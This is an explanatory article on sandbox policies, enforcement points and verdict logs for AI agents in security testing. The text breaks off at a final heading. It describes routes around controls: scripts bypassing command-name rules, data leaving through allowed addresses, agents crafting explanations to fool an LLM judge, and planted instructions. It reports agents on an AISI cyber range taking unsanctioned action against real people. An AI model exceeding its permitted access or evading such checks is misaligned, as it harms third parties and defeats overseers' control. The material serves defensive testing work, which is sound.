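# Sandbox policy verdicts for AI agents running code during security testing

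## What is a sandbox policy, and what is a verdict?

A sandbox policy is a set of written rules about which commands an AI agent may run, which files it may read or change, and which network addresses it may reach. A verdict is the result of applying the policy to one attempted action, usually allow, deny or ask a human. Companies write these policies to keep coding assistants away from passwords and live servers. Policies for security testing are harder to write because a test often consists of asking an agent to break into something.

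An agent is a language model that works through a task over many steps. The model only produces text, so it needs a second piece of software, the harness, to act as an agent. The harness gives the model its task, finds any request in the model's output to run a command or open a file (a tool call), carries it out and returns the result so that the model can choose its next step. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a January 2026 guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, says that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together. A tester who changes what the harness permits is therefore testing a different agent, even if the model is the same.

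The agent's commands run in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the host machine and other systems. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, maintains an open-source testing framework called Inspect, which stays outside the sandbox and sends commands into it at the model's request. Nobody can vet those commands beforehand because they come directly from the agent under test. It is also hard to predict, according to AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, which tools an agent will need during a long task, how skilled it will be, or whether it will pursue aims that its testers did not set.

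### Tests of attack and tests of behaviour

Some security tests measure what an agent can attack. In a capture-the-flag task, the agent must break into a target to find a hidden piece of data, the flag. The target is often a second sandbox next to the agent's own. An example in AISI's *Sandboxing*, a chapter of the Inspect documentation, labels this second sandbox "victim". A cyber range is a larger exercise that uses a simulated network to mimic real systems. In one that AISI used in July 2026, the agent had to compromise three connected simulated environments and retrieve a final flag (OpenAI, 2026).

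Other tests measure an agent's behavior, such as whether it follows its instructions, games the scoring, or sabotages work when it has the chance. Developers run both kinds. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety report Anthropic released with the model in February 2026, contains an alignment assessment that covers reward hacking and sabotage, and a separate set of evaluations for dangerous capabilities.

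When a sandbox blocks a command in a test of hacking skill, the agent may miss a solution it would otherwise have found, and its score then understates its skill. In a test of how the agent behaves, the blocked attempt may be exactly what the tester was looking for.

### Isolation, policy and instruction

*Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an isolation mechanism, which enforces boundaries, from a policy, which sets what the environment may reach. People easily confuse the two. Isolation determines whether code in the sandbox can get at the host's files, the host's other programs or a neighbouring sandbox. The tester chooses what the policy permits, both inside the boundary and across it.

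Stronger isolation does not fix a permissive policy. Houlamy and colleagues argue that a small virtual machine with its own operating system would enforce the same boundaries more reliably than a container, which shares the core of the host's operating system, but would leave in place whatever access the tester had granted. On AISI's range in July 2026, virtual machines separated the agents from AISI's other systems, and AISI's *Incident Report* found that no agent tried to break out. Yet a few agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations over an internet connection that AISI had deliberately switched on. Testers need strong isolation as well as a restrictive policy, because no policy can stop an agent that defeats the isolation mechanism.

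A tester can also end up with a policy without having written one. When Inspect generates the configuration for a container, it includes a line that switches the network off. If the tester supplies a custom configuration, it replaces the generated one entirely, so that line is lost, and the container software's default is a network with outbound internet access. The AISI documentation warns about this. It also warns that the "no network" line restricts only processes inside the container, so a web-search tool that runs in the harness, outside the sandbox, can still reach the internet.

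An instruction in the prompt is different from both isolation and policy. A tester may write "do not use the internet" at the top of the task, and the model may well comply, but the instruction does not stop it if it tries to connect. Anthropic explains in the documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, that permission rules are "enforced by Claude Code, not by the model", while instructions affect what the model tries to do but not what the harness allows. An instruction can also be false. In capture-the-flag tests that the security firm Irregular ran in 2026, the models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but OpenAI reports that a misconfiguration had given it to them.

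A rule can also exist without an instruction. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark in which the policy restricts every process in the environment and nobody tells the agent about it. The agent discovers each limit when something fails, as any other program would. Instructions are still useful, and AISI listed the absence of any guidance on using the open internet among the likely causes of its July incident. But an instruction produces no verdict, because no software makes a decision that could be logged.

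### Verdicts and defaults

The rules cover which commands may run and with what privileges, which files the agent may read and which it may write, and what network access it has. Not every tool covers all three. An add-on for Inspect, described in PyPI's *Inspect Policy Sandbox Extension*, has allow and deny lists for running commands, reading files and writing files, but none for network addresses, so its users must control network access another way.

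Agentjail is a small tool that checks the tool calls of coding agents, and its documentation, *Verdicts*, calls the resulting decision a "verdict". Every call gets one of three verdicts. An allowed call goes through as the agent intended. An "ask" holds the call until someone confirms it. A denied call never reaches the command line, and the agent receives the reason, such as "Blocked: command targets sensitive path ~/.ssh/". Many computers keep login keys in that folder.

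When rules overlap, the usual convention is to apply the strictest one, so deny overrides ask and ask overrides allow. In Claude Code, this holds even when the less strict rule is more specific. For example, if a rule denies every command for a cloud service, the user cannot use an allow rule to permit one harmless command.

"Ask" is awkward for testers because the action waits until somebody answers. That suits a programmer at the screen better than a laboratory that runs the same challenge a hundred times overnight. Claude Code has a mode in which a classifier, another AI system, reviews actions in the person's place. Other tools have no "ask" value. The Inspect add-on has only allow and deny lists, and so do the network rules in *Local policy*, the documentation for a sandbox product from Docker, the container software company.

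A policy also has a default for actions that no rule mentions. Under default deny, the policy blocks everything except what is on its allowlist, the list of permitted commands, paths or addresses. Under default allow, everything passes unless a rule blocks it. Docker offers three presets for network traffic. "Open" allows everything. "Balanced" denies by default but comes with an allowlist of common development sites, such as package managers and code hosts. "Locked Down" blocks all outbound traffic, including the connection to the model's provider, so a user whose agent depends on a hosted model must allow at least that address before the agent can work.

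By contrast, agentjail allows calls by default. It also allows a call when the checking tool breaks down, so that infrastructure trouble doesn't silently interrupt the agent's work. That may be a sensible trade-off on a programmer's laptop, but in a security test it makes an "allow" hard to interpret. An "allow" could mean that a rule's author considered and accepted that kind of action, that nobody thought of it, or that the checker was down.

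### One task under a small policy

Suppose a tester gives an agent a harmless task, which is to install a JavaScript project's packages and run its test script. The policy below shows how verdicts are assigned to the commands involved. It is adapted from examples in TanStack's *Policy*, the documentation of an open-source toolkit for building agents. The command `pnpm` is a package manager, and `sudo` runs a command with administrator rights.

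- Commands: allow `pnpm test`; ask about `pnpm install`; deny anything that begins with `sudo`.
- Files: allow writing in the project folder.
- Network: allow only the public registry that stores JavaScript packages.
- Any other command: ask.

| Attempted action | Rule that applies | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Run `pnpm install` | on the "ask" list | ask; the tester approves |
| Download packages from the registry | address on the allowlist | allow |
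| Save the packages in the project folder | file writing permitted | allow |
| A newly installed package sends usage statistics to its maker | address not on the allowlist | deny |
| Run `sudo apt install` to add a missing system library | `sudo` denied | deny |
| Run `pnpm test` | exact match on the "allow" list | allow |
| Run `pnpm test --verbose` for more detail | no match, so the default applies | ask |

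The agent issued four commands and the policy returned seven verdicts. The tester's approval of `pnpm install` did not cover everything the installation then tried to do, because the network rule applies to whatever program makes the connection. OpenAI says that package managers and test runners started by its coding agent, Codex, also inherit the sandbox's limits. The verdicts also come from different programs. In the Docker version of the TanStack toolkit, the harness checks the commands, while a network proxy, through which all outbound traffic must pass, checks the addresses and does not receive the command lines.

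The last row looks silly but is typical. A rule without a wildcard matches only one exact string, so a request for more detailed output from an approved test script goes to a human. The verdict depends on the wording of the rule, not on how dangerous the command is. Literal matching also means that the policy allows `pnpm test` whatever the test script contains, and the agent may edit that script because it is in the project folder. Only the file and network rules limit what the approved command can do.

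None of the seven verdicts shows whether the agent completed its task. In Anthropic's guide, a trial is one attempt at a task, the transcript is the full record of the trial, the outcome is the state of the environment at the end, and a grader is the logic that scores the performance. Verdicts are issued one at a time during the trial, while the score covers the whole trial. The agent in the example can therefore receive two denials and still pass if the project's tests run without the missing library, and another agent can fail without breaking any rule. The terminology is slightly confusing because Houlamy and colleagues use "verdict" for the grader's pass or fail. Davidovich and colleagues avoid this ambiguity in their benchmark, where the policy blocks actions and a separate verifier outside the sandbox issues the PASS or FAIL.

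### Why testers switch the cyber classifiers off

Outside the laboratory, an agent that starts hacking usually runs into its model provider's cyber classifiers before any sandbox rule applies. These are AI systems that watch the model's use and block requests that look like attacks. Anthropic has published a list of what the classifiers for its model Claude Fable 5 should block, including penetration testing (authorised break-ins that probe a system's defences), writing exploits, gaining higher privileges on a machine and escaping from containers. Anthropic acknowledges that professionals do all of this legitimately, but it blocks the work until it can better tell who is asking. It also blocks many innocent requests that fall within a safety margin, which it set wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

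Capture-the-flag tasks and cyber ranges are designed to measure those skills. With the classifiers on, a tester could not tell whether a low score meant that the agent cannot hack or that the filter blocked it. When Houlamy and colleagues set a model with its safeguards active to attack the original graders of two coding benchmarks, the safeguards intervened in 264 of 360 attempts, and the team concluded that the remaining 96 were too few for any general claim. AISI therefore has the classifiers disabled to assess a model's maximum capability, and calls this common practice in the field. OpenAI gives the same reason for lowering safeguards in some outside tests of its models. It makes sense to leave safeguards on when testing how a product performs as customers receive it, as Davidovich and colleagues did with Fable 5.

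Switching the classifiers off removes a layer of protection while the agent is under orders to attack. The remaining protections are the model's training, any monitoring the testers have set up, and the sandbox with its policy. Testers can't rely much on training, since they are testing a new model partly to find out how it behaves. The policy therefore matters more than in ordinary use, where the provider's filters also offer protection. A loose rule that would be a minor lapse on a programmer's laptop can be the only barrier between an attacking agent and somebody else's server.

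A policy that denies nearly everything increases containment but reduces realism. Containment is the degree to which a test's effects stay inside the test environment, and realism is the degree to which the test resembles the conditions it is meant to inform us about. A human attacker can look things up, download tools and rent servers. An agent without a network can do none of that, so its failure in a sealed sandbox is weak evidence about what it could do outside one. AISI gave its agents internet access so that they would work under conditions closer to those of a capable human attacker, but the same connection let them reach people who had no part in the test. The two aims do not always conflict. Allowing access to a package registry, for example, gives up little containment and spares the agent an artificial handicap. But every address a tester adds for realism is also a place the test's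 effects can reach.

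## How does a sandbox turn a written rule into a decision?

A rule such as "no writing in `/etc`" takes effect at an enforcement point, where a program compares the rule with what the agent is attempting. Testers commonly use a wrapper around the agent's tool calls, the kernel (the core of the operating system) or a network proxy as the enforcement point. Each receives different information about the same action, so a rule that works at one point can fail at another. The wrapper receives the command as the agent wrote it, the kernel receives the running program's requests, and the proxy receives outgoing traffic.

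### A wrapper around tool calls

UK AISI's *Sandboxes*, a guide for people who build their own, describes in detail the three main methods Inspect uses to act on a sandbox. `exec` runs a command, `read_file` reads a file and `write_file` writes one. A wrapper around the real sandbox checks each request and passes on the ones it permits.

The Inspect add-on `inspect-policy-sandbox` is a wrapper of this kind. UK AISI's *Inspect Extensions* lists it under Arnab Mitra's name. Its allow and deny lists are called `allow_exec`, `deny_exec`, `allow_read`, `deny_read`, `allow_write` and `deny_write`. Each entry is a glob pattern, in which `*` stands for any run of characters. Under some conventions those characters can include a slash, so `/etc/*` covers `/etc/ssh/sshd_config`, while under others it covers only what is directly inside `/etc`. Mitra does not specify which convention applies.

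The sample policy on the extension's PyPI page denies two commands, `rm`, which deletes files, and `curl`, which transfers data over a network. It also denies writing to `/etc/*`, where Linux keeps system settings. Here is what it should do with three attempts:

| Attempted action | Method | Matching rule | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run `rm old.log` | `exec` | `rm` in `deny_exec` | deny |
| Save a new version of `/etc/hosts` | `write_file` | `/etc/*` in `deny_write` | deny |
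| Run `python tidy.py`, a script that deletes `old.log` | `exec` | none | allow |

When the wrapper denies a request, it logs the violation and raises a `SandboxPolicyViolationError`, a subtype of `PermissionError`, Python's standard error for a missing permission. Inspect treats a `PermissionError` from any of the three methods as expected. A tool may handle an expected error itself or pass it back to the model, which can then try something else. So the agent will usually see what looks like an ordinary permission problem.

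The Python script deletes the file that the policy protected from `rm`, because a rule on a command's name covers only that program, and many others can delete files. The file lists have a similar gap. If the agent prints a file with a shell command, Inspect receives a call to `exec`, and `deny_read` has no file request to match. Some tools start a shell and pass it the agent's whole command line as an argument, so the first program named in the request is the shell. Testers should try their rules through the tools that the agent will use.

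The tester could block Python as well, but that would also block harmless work. In *AgentBouncer*, Joos and Pradel (2026) tested coding agents under AgentSpec, a set of fixed rules, one of which refuses any call to Python. That rule stopped most of the attacks that the researchers had hidden in scripts. It also made about a quarter of harmless tool calls fail, because coding agents use Python constantly, and the agents submitted mostly untested code. Attacks hidden inside a tool with an innocent name still succeeded 89% of the time because no rule matched the name.

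Mitra's documentation does not explain how the allow and deny lists combine, in either version 0.1.2 or 0.1.4. The sample policy has only deny lists, which makes sense only if unlisted actions are allowed. A non-empty `allow_exec` would presumably block every command not on it, because the documentation calls it a whitelist. But a command that matches both lists could be allowed or blocked, and a tester has to run one to find out.

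Another problem is that copying the sample unchanged provides three deny rules but no isolation, because the sample names `local` as the inner sandbox, the one that the wrapper protects. UK AISI explains that `local` runs commands in the same file system as the evaluation, and recommends it only for people who already work inside another sandbox.

### The kernel

To open a file, start another program or connect to a network, a program must make a request to the kernel, called a system call. A rule on system calls applies equally to `rm`, to the Python script and to anything the script starts.

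On Linux, the usual tool for filtering system calls is seccomp. Its original form permitted only four calls and killed any process that tried another. The extended form, seccomp-bpf, runs a small filter on each call, according to *Sandbox2 Explained*, Google's documentation of its sandbox for untrusted programs. The filter can let the call through, skip it and return a dummy value, send the process a signal, kill the process, or notify a supervising program. Sandbox2 kills the process on a violation unless the user configures it otherwise. An agent whose command is killed this way may well mistake the kill for an ordinary crash.

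System-call filters work well for blocking whole types of operation but are clumsy for rules about particular files. Landlock, another Linux feature, restricts a process to a set of file paths. OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox for agents, uses both and puts the rules for the kernel and the network proxy in a single policy file. The example below follows the format in NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference* and would let an agent install JavaScript packages and do little else online.

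```yaml
version: 1
filesystem_policy:
  read_only: [/usr, /lib]
  read_write: [/sandbox, /tmp]
landlock:
  compatibility: hard_requirement
process:
  run_as_user: sandbox
network_policies:
  packages:
    endpoints:
      - host: registry.npmjs.org
        port: 443
        access: read-only
        protocol: rest
        enforcement: enforce
    binaries:
      - path: /usr/bin/npm
      - path: /usr/bin/node
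```

A supervisor program starts before the agent. According to NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works*, it applies the file rules, gives up its privileges and launches the agent as a restricted child process. The agent then can't access paths missing from both file lists, except for some that OpenShell adds because programs need them to run. One is `/etc`, which the agent can read even though the file above omits it. OpenShell rejects a policy that makes the whole disk writable or runs the agent as root, the administrator account. Both the agent's unprivileged account and the system-call filter restrict attempts to gain administrator rights with `sudo`. The file and process rules stay fixed for the life of the sandbox, but an operator can change the network rules during a run.

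The kernel receives each operation without its purpose. It can detect that a program is trying to open a settings file, but not whether the task calls for it. Network traffic is even harder to judge. Joos and Pradel point out that, at this level, installing a package and sending stolen data to an attacker look the same, because both connect to an IP address on port 443, usually with encrypted content.

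### A network proxy

A proxy can tell those two connections apart because it receives the name of the destination and, if it decrypts the traffic, the request itself. This works only if traffic cannot bypass the proxy. OpenShell puts each sandbox in its own network with the proxy as the only exit, so a program that ignores its proxy settings cannot connect to anything outside the sandbox.

OpenShell's proxy denies connections by default and allows one only if the host, port and program all match the same policy entry. NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* says the proxy identifies the program by querying the kernel for the file that is running. The proxy also takes a digital fingerprint of that file on first use and denies the connection if someone later swaps the file. The policy above lists `node`, the program that runs JavaScript,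 because the package manager depends on it. Any other script that `node` runs can therefore reach the registry too, which is a smaller version of the wrapper's gap.

According to Docker's *Policies*, a user who wants to cover a domain and its subdomains needs separate rules for `example.com` and `*.example.com`, because neither rule covers the other. A permitted name may also lead to an internal address, so OpenShell looks up the IP address behind each name and blocks internal addresses that the policy has not declared. Otherwise an agent could use a harmless-looking name to reach an internal database, or the service from which cloud machines fetch information about themselves.

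The `protocol` line determines how much of an allowed connection the proxy can see. Without it, the proxy checks the host, port and program once and then relays the data without inspecting it, so the agent can send anything. With `protocol: rest`, the proxy decrypts the traffic and checks every web request, and `access: read-only` then permits requests that fetch data but not those that change it. An agent that breaks such a rule gets a "403 Forbidden" response describing the violation, which is far more informative than a killed process. Data can still leave through a fully inspected connection, and NVIDIA warns that every allowed address could receive the agent's files, credentials or conversation history.

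If an entry has no `enforcement` line, it defaults to `audit`, which logs a violation and lets the request through. NVIDIA recommends starting in this mode to check that the rules fit the traffic, then switching to `enforce`. But the complete example in its reference sets `enforce` only for GitHub, the code-hosting site. The entry for the JavaScript registry is labeled "read-only" but has no `enforcement` line, so by NVIDIA's stated default the sandbox would let an attempt to publish there through. In a security test, someone who read only the access rules would think the sandbox had blocked the attempt.

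### What a monitor can enforce

These three mechanisms are all attempts to build a reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by an untrusted program to use a protected resource. The classic requirements are that programs cannot avoid it or tamper with it, and that it is small enough for people to verify. The first requirement, known as complete mediation, means that the system must check every access to every object. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder made it one of their design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975).

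Whether a check is complete depends on what counts as an access. Mitra's wrapper checks every request that Inspect makes, but most of what a script does never becomes a request to Inspect. The check also has to come before the action. Joos and Pradel tested AgentSentinel, a defence that monitors system events, has a language model assess them afterwards, and kills the process if the model judges them harmful. It killed the process after the full damage was done in 24 attacks, and after part of the damage was done in 37 more. In one example, a tool described as validating code changes also deleted a system password file, and AgentSentinel flagged the deletion as harmful only after the file was gone.

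A monitor that watches a run and stops it on a violation cannot enforce every policy, even if it sees everything in time. Fred Schneider showed in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, which are policies where every violation happens at a definite step, the monitor can recognise it from the run so far, and nothing later can undo it. One example is "Never connect to the internet after reading the password file." The monitor cannot enforce "Eventually remove every tool you install", because at any moment the agent could still do it later.

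A monitor can't enforce the rule "Reveal nothing about the password" directly, because whether a message reveals something depends on what the agent would have sent if the password had been different, and the monitor observes only the run that took place. A designer has to replace it with a stricter rule, such as allowing no messages after the agent has read the password file. The monitor can enforce that rule, but it will also block harmless messages.

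### Rules over a history of events

Most of the rules so far look at one action at a time. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, present FORGE, a monitor whose rules can refer to everything that led up to an action. FORGE records each message, tool call and tool result in a graph, and links two events wherever the earlier one could have influenced the later one. Its users write rules in Datalog, a logic language that originated in database research. The team's main example is a single line:

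`Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).`

FORGE blocks an action if it sends something to an outside recipient, has been influenced by untrusted material and carries sensitive data. Further rules define the last two conditions. An event is tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on a tainted event, however many steps back. The label for sensitive data spreads in the same way.

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a supplier's document that contains a planted instruction to send internal data to a stranger. The agent reads the document, opens a confidential file and tries to send an email. A rule about emails alone would have to allow all outside mail or none. FORGE can block this email because it depends on both the supplier's document and the confidential file, and still allow an outside email that depends only on public material. In five trials of a similar scenario,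 an agent with only a written warning against leaking data sent the secret every time, while FORGE stopped it every time. A tester could use the same kind of rule to let an agent browse the web only until it reads a file of real credentials.

FORGE cannot determine which messages a model used to produce a piece of output, so it applies one of Schneider's stricter substitutes and treats the output as dependent on every message the model had in its context. An agent that has read an untrusted document and a sensitive file can then no longer email anyone outside, even about something unrelated to either.

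Palumbo and colleagues measured how FORGE's policies affect an agent's usefulness on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office and banking tasks with planted instructions meant to divert the agent. With a simple built-in defence that kept repeating the user's request, 14.1% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 83.7% of ordinary tasks. FORGE cut successful attacks to 0.9% with a policy that checks where each action and its details came from, but the agent then completed only 62.5% of ordinary tasks. Under a less selective policy, which forbids consequential actions once the agent has seen untrusted content, 0.6% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 33.2% of ordinary tasks. AgentDojo counts some attacks as successful even if the agent only attempts the harmful call. When Palumbo and colleagues counted fully blocked attempts as failed attacks, the success rate under the first policy fell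 to 0.2%.

FORGE formally guarantees that an action the policy denies will not run, provided that FORGE intercepts every relevant action and records events and their links correctly. It attaches to the agent framework's tool calls and to common web libraries. A program that opens a raw network connection bypasses it, as does the text of the agent's final answer in the AgentDojo tests. A customer-service agent has little reason to write its own network code, but an agent in a hacking test does so routinely, so FORGE would need a kernel rule or a proxy underneath it for that use. The policy also has to be right. FORGE can use a language model to translate rules from plain English, but the FORGE team says this step carries no guarantee.

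Knowledge of earlier actions may matter more than the choice of rule language. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) gave the same facts about an agent's tools and task to three checkers: hand-written program code, logic rules and a language model. All three decided all 20 scenarios correctly. Removing the rules about combinations of actions and about mismatches between a tool's stated and actual behavior substantially reduced performance. Twenty scenarios are not many, and the three checkers might well perform differently on a harder set.

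### A language model as the judge

Even rules that take earlier events into account require someone to foresee what the agent will need. AgentBouncer, a system by Joos and Pradel, uses a language model to decide the unforeseen cases. It uses seccomp to hold each system call that concerns files, running programs, processes or the network until it has decided whether to allow the call. Network requests also go through a proxy, so that the model receives the full web address and content.

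AgentBouncer first checks whether it has already decided the same request in the same run, and then whether the request matches a fixed profile of 60 allow rules that cover things like system libraries. If neither check settles the request, it asks the model, which receives the user's task, the agent's current tool call, the agent's stated reason for that call and the request itself. The model judges whether the request is necessary for the task and whether it is safe. Its instructions are to deny unsafe requests however necessary they seem, and to require more certainty about safety when a request seems less necessary. The right decision can depend on the task. For example, adding a line to `.bashrc`, a file of commands that run whenever a shell opens, is fine if the user wants to change a shell setting but suspicious if the user wants a README updated.

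A denied call fails with a permission error, as if the program lacked the right to make it, but the rest of the command keeps running. Afterwards, the agent receives a note about what the model denied.

Joos and Pradel tested this with 85 harmful goals, such as stealing data or deleting system files. They delivered each goal in four ways, for 340 attacks in all, while the agent was fixing a real software bug. The other two columns below come from runs without an attack.

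| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Bugs fixed | Harmless tool calls that failed because of the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 71.5% | none |
| AgentSpec (fixed rules on tool calls) | 28.8% | 63.5% | 25.9% |
| AgentSentinel (model judges events afterwards) | 33.8% | 76.5% | 2.5% |
| AgentBouncer with its fixed profile only | 0% | 8.2% | 13.9% |
| AgentBouncer with the model | 10.6% | 72.9% | 0.25% |

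The version without the model is a pure default-deny policy. It stopped every attack but made the agent nearly useless, mainly because no rule let it save changes to the code. This test is slightly unfair to fixed rules, since a tester who knew the task would have added that rule. Joos and Pradel accept that a fixed policy may be enough when tasks follow a known pattern, as many security tests do.

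With the model, AgentBouncer wrongly denied something in 3.4% of harmless tool calls, but few of those calls failed as a result. The most common case in the attack runs was a program like `ls`, which lists files and tries to look up their owners' names in a system file. If it cannot, it prints the owners' numbers instead. Such mistakes do little harm because AgentBouncer judges individual system calls rather than whole commands. The slowdown is a bigger drawback. The average run went from 60 to 108 seconds, even though the model had to decide fewer than eight of the roughly 28,000 requests in a typical run.

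Most of the 36 successful attacks consisted of steps that look harmless alone, such as reading a file that might be sensitive. Some succeeded because the model was told that a program was trying to write to `.bashrc` but not what it would write. Two succeeded because of remembered decisions. AgentBouncer lets the model extend an approval to everything below a folder. In one run, the model approved a harmless read under `/sys` and extended the approval to all of `/sys`, which later covered the attack's target file.

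These error rates do not apply to security testing. In the experiment, the agent worked for an honest user and someone else was the attacker, whereas in a capture-the-flag task the agent itself is the attacker. The judge would therefore interfere with the task, just as a provider's cyber classifiers do. A tester could rewrite the judge's guidelines to permit attacks only on the target, but Joos and Pradel did not try that.

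The judge also reads the agent's own explanation of what it is doing, so a capable agent could write explanations designed to get a request past the judge. Attacks that put their text into the user's task, where the judge would see it, succeeded 14.1% of the time, against 7.1% for other attacks, though mostly when the goal was not clearly harmful. Unlike a fixed rule, a model may also decide the same request differently on another day, so two trials under the same policy may not have faced the same limits.

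### Conflicting rules and broken checks

FORGE, AgentBouncer's profile and OpenShell all follow the usual convention that a denial overrides a permission, so a tester can grant broad access and then remove parts of it. One of NVIDIA's examples gives an agent read and write access to GitHub but denies requests that submit code reviews or change the protection of important branches. Google's sandbox also ranks policies by author, so its built-in policy against always-dangerous system calls overrides whatever the user writes.

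Other tools resolve conflicts between rules differently. *Codex CLI Security Testing Tools* (2026), a guide to OpenAI's coding agent, includes a network policy that allows the JavaScript registry and GitHub and denies `*` (everything). According to a comment beside the policy, installing packages should succeed, which is possible only if the specific rule overrides the general one. In Claude Code, where a denial overrides even a more specific permission, the equivalent rules would block every address. The same policy text can therefore have a different effect when someone copies it from one tool to another.

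The guide also shows how to test a policy by running a few commands under it before involving an agent. Under its sample policy, `npm install` should work, while `curl` to an unknown site and `cat .env`, which prints a file that often holds passwords, should both fail. On a managed computer, the user's own file may not be the whole policy, so the user can repeat the check with the company's central configuration included. Docker's *Organization policies* explains that the outcome there depends on which company policies apply to the user, what rules those policies contain, and how they relate to the rules on the user's own machine.

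Policies can also change during a run. When an agent requests an address that is not on the list, OpenShell blocks the request and shows it to an operator. If the operator approves, the address becomes part of that sandbox's policy until someone destroys the sandbox. Two trials that start from the same policy file can therefore end under different rules.

When a check breaks and cannot reach a decision, it can fail closed, blocking the action, or fail open, letting it through as agentjail does. OpenShell does either, depending on the problem. If it loads a policy file from disk and finds it invalid, it falls back to a restrictive default. But if the kernel does not support Landlock, then under the default setting, `best_effort`, OpenShell logs a warning and starts the agent without Landlock's file rules. NVIDIA considers this appropriate for most deployments because the setting also tolerates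 harmless problems, such as a listed folder that does not exist. Under the alternative, `hard_requirement`, the sandbox does not start if any listed path is unavailable.

The stricter setting is better for a security test, because a sandbox that won't start delays the tester, while one that starts without its file rules may let an attacking agent into files the policy was supposed to protect. Inspect is similarly strict about faults in the sandbox itself. It reports a denied permission to the model, but if it loses the connection to a container, for instance, it ends the trial with an error so that the agent does not continue in a broken environment.

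## What should the record of a verdict contain, and what can it prove?

When `inspect-policy-sandbox` denies a request, the agent gets a permission error and the tester gets a log entry. According to the extension's PyPI page, the entry is a `SandboxEvent` with `result=1` and `reason="policy"`.

The exit code alone would be nearly useless for finding blocked attempts. Programs return this number when they finish, 0 for success and often 1 for an ordinary failure. The search tool `grep` returns 1 when it finds no match, and many test runners return 1 when a test fails. A tester who searched the log for 1 would find blocked attempts mixed in with failed searches and broken scripts, and only the reason field separates them. The reason "policy" does not identify the rule, so the tester has to work back from the command to one of the six lists, which gets tedious as the lists grow from three patterns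 to sixty.

The stored log may also lack the reason for a verdict. AISI's *inspect_ai.event*, the reference for Inspect's log format, doesn't list `reason` among the fields of a `SandboxEvent`. It also describes `result` as the result of `exec`, so it documents no field for the 1 from a denied file read. The extension may store both anyway. A tester can check by triggering one denied command and one denied file read, then opening the stored log. Inspect also cuts the input and output in these events to 100 lines, so a long script that the agent passed to a command may be incomplete in the log.

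Inspect's `ApprovalEvent`, which records reviews of tool calls, is a better format for verdicts. It contains the call, the approver's name, an optional explanation and one of five decisions: approve, modify, reject, escalate to another approver, or terminate. If the approver modifies a call, the event keeps both the original and the modified version. But the approval covers only the call as the agent wrote it. An approver may allow a `curl` call that the wrapper then denies, which leaves both an approval and a violation in the log for one attempt, so counting events as attempts gives the wrong total.

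### The Docker and OpenShell logs

Docker's sandbox product has two records of network decisions. Docker's *Monitoring policies* describes the short one, the output of the command `sbx policy log`. Docker's *Record reference* sets out the long one, an audit record with more than twenty fields that belongs to Docker's tools for managing policy across a company. OpenShell writes a line for each decision, in a format that NVIDIA's *Sandbox Logging* explains. Without the time stamp, a denial looks like this:

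`NET:OPEN [MED] DENIED /usr/bin/node(412) -> stats.example.com:443 [policy:- engine:opa] [reason:no matching policy]`

The line gives the program and its process number, the destination, the policy entry that matched (a dash means none did), the component that decided, and the reason.

| | Docker, short log | Docker, audit record | OpenShell, decision line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | last request only, with a count | every event | every event |
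| Sandbox | name | permanent ID | one log per sandbox |
| Who made the attempt | not recorded | the agent's name, if Docker has it | program and process number |
| Destination | host | host and port; also method and path if the policy checks each web request | host and port; also the web address if the proxy inspects requests |
| Rule | rule name | rule name and policy ID | policy name |
| Reason for a denial | sometimes | a code and a text | a short phrase |
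| Policy version | no | no | separate entry when a policy loads |
| Enforced or only observed | no | yes | no separate field |
| What happened next | no | separate execution records | separate entries when processes start and exit |

The short Docker log merges repeated requests. In Docker's example, 42 requests to Anthropic's servers share one row, which shows only the time of the last request. That is enough to find out why a download failed, but not whether the agent contacted a site before or after it opened a password file. The log also leaves out decisions about files.

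Docker's audit record is the most informative about denials because it has separate codes for six causes: a matching deny rule, a request that no rule allowed, an expired copy of the policy, a failed evaluation, a malformed request, and a user whose company policy Docker could not determine. A tester should separate these before counting denials, since an expired policy is a problem with the test's infrastructure, not with the agent. OpenShell's denials should also be separated by reason, because they include failed lookups of a site's address, and a count of all "DENIED" lines can therefore include requests with a mistyped site name.

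Docker's audit record deliberately omits prompts, agent output, parameter values and the query string, which is the part of a web address after the question mark. This keeps passwords out of the log, but it also means a reviewer can establish that an agent contacted an allowed site but not what it sent there.

### Observe mode

OpenShell's `audit` setting logs a violation but lets the request through. This is one form of observe mode, a term from *Sandbox / Dry-Run Mode*, the documentation for the open-source policy tool AI Agent Assembly. In observe mode, that tool logs each action it would have denied as a "shadow event", with the verdict that would have applied, the reason, and the marker `dry_run: true`. It also lets through actions that would have waited for a person, and passes text on without removing the secrets that a rule would normally remove.

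Like NVIDIA, AI Agent Assembly recommends the mode for trying out new rules. It suggests observing for about a week, correcting the rules, and then doing a second, shorter check before enforcing them. A tester would do this on a harmless task before the real test. A team can also run a standard task automatically whenever someone proposes a policy change, and reject the change if the new policy would have denied any action in the task.

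The number of shadow events does not predict the number of denials under enforcement. An agent in observe mode gets no error, so it has no reason to retry or look for another way in. One shadow event could correspond to twenty real denials from a persistent agent, or to a single denial after which the agent gives up. This can be useful in a test of behaviour, because the tester sees where the agent would go without the policy interfering. But observe mode doesn't block anything, so a test of attack skills is safe only inside a second boundary that enforces its rules.

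Every record should include the enforcement mode, since an operator can change it during a run. In AI Agent Assembly's tool, an action that has already passed the check under observe mode goes ahead even if enforcement starts a moment later. The mode field can also be confusing, as a sample record from Docker shows. Docker presents the record as a request that a deny rule blocked, and the decision is a denial, but the enforcement mode is `audit`, which Docker defines as recording decisions without enforcing policy. Perhaps the mode refers only to the company's policy, and a rule on the user's own machine blocked the request. A reviewer could not be sure from the record alone that the connection failed.

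### A sample record

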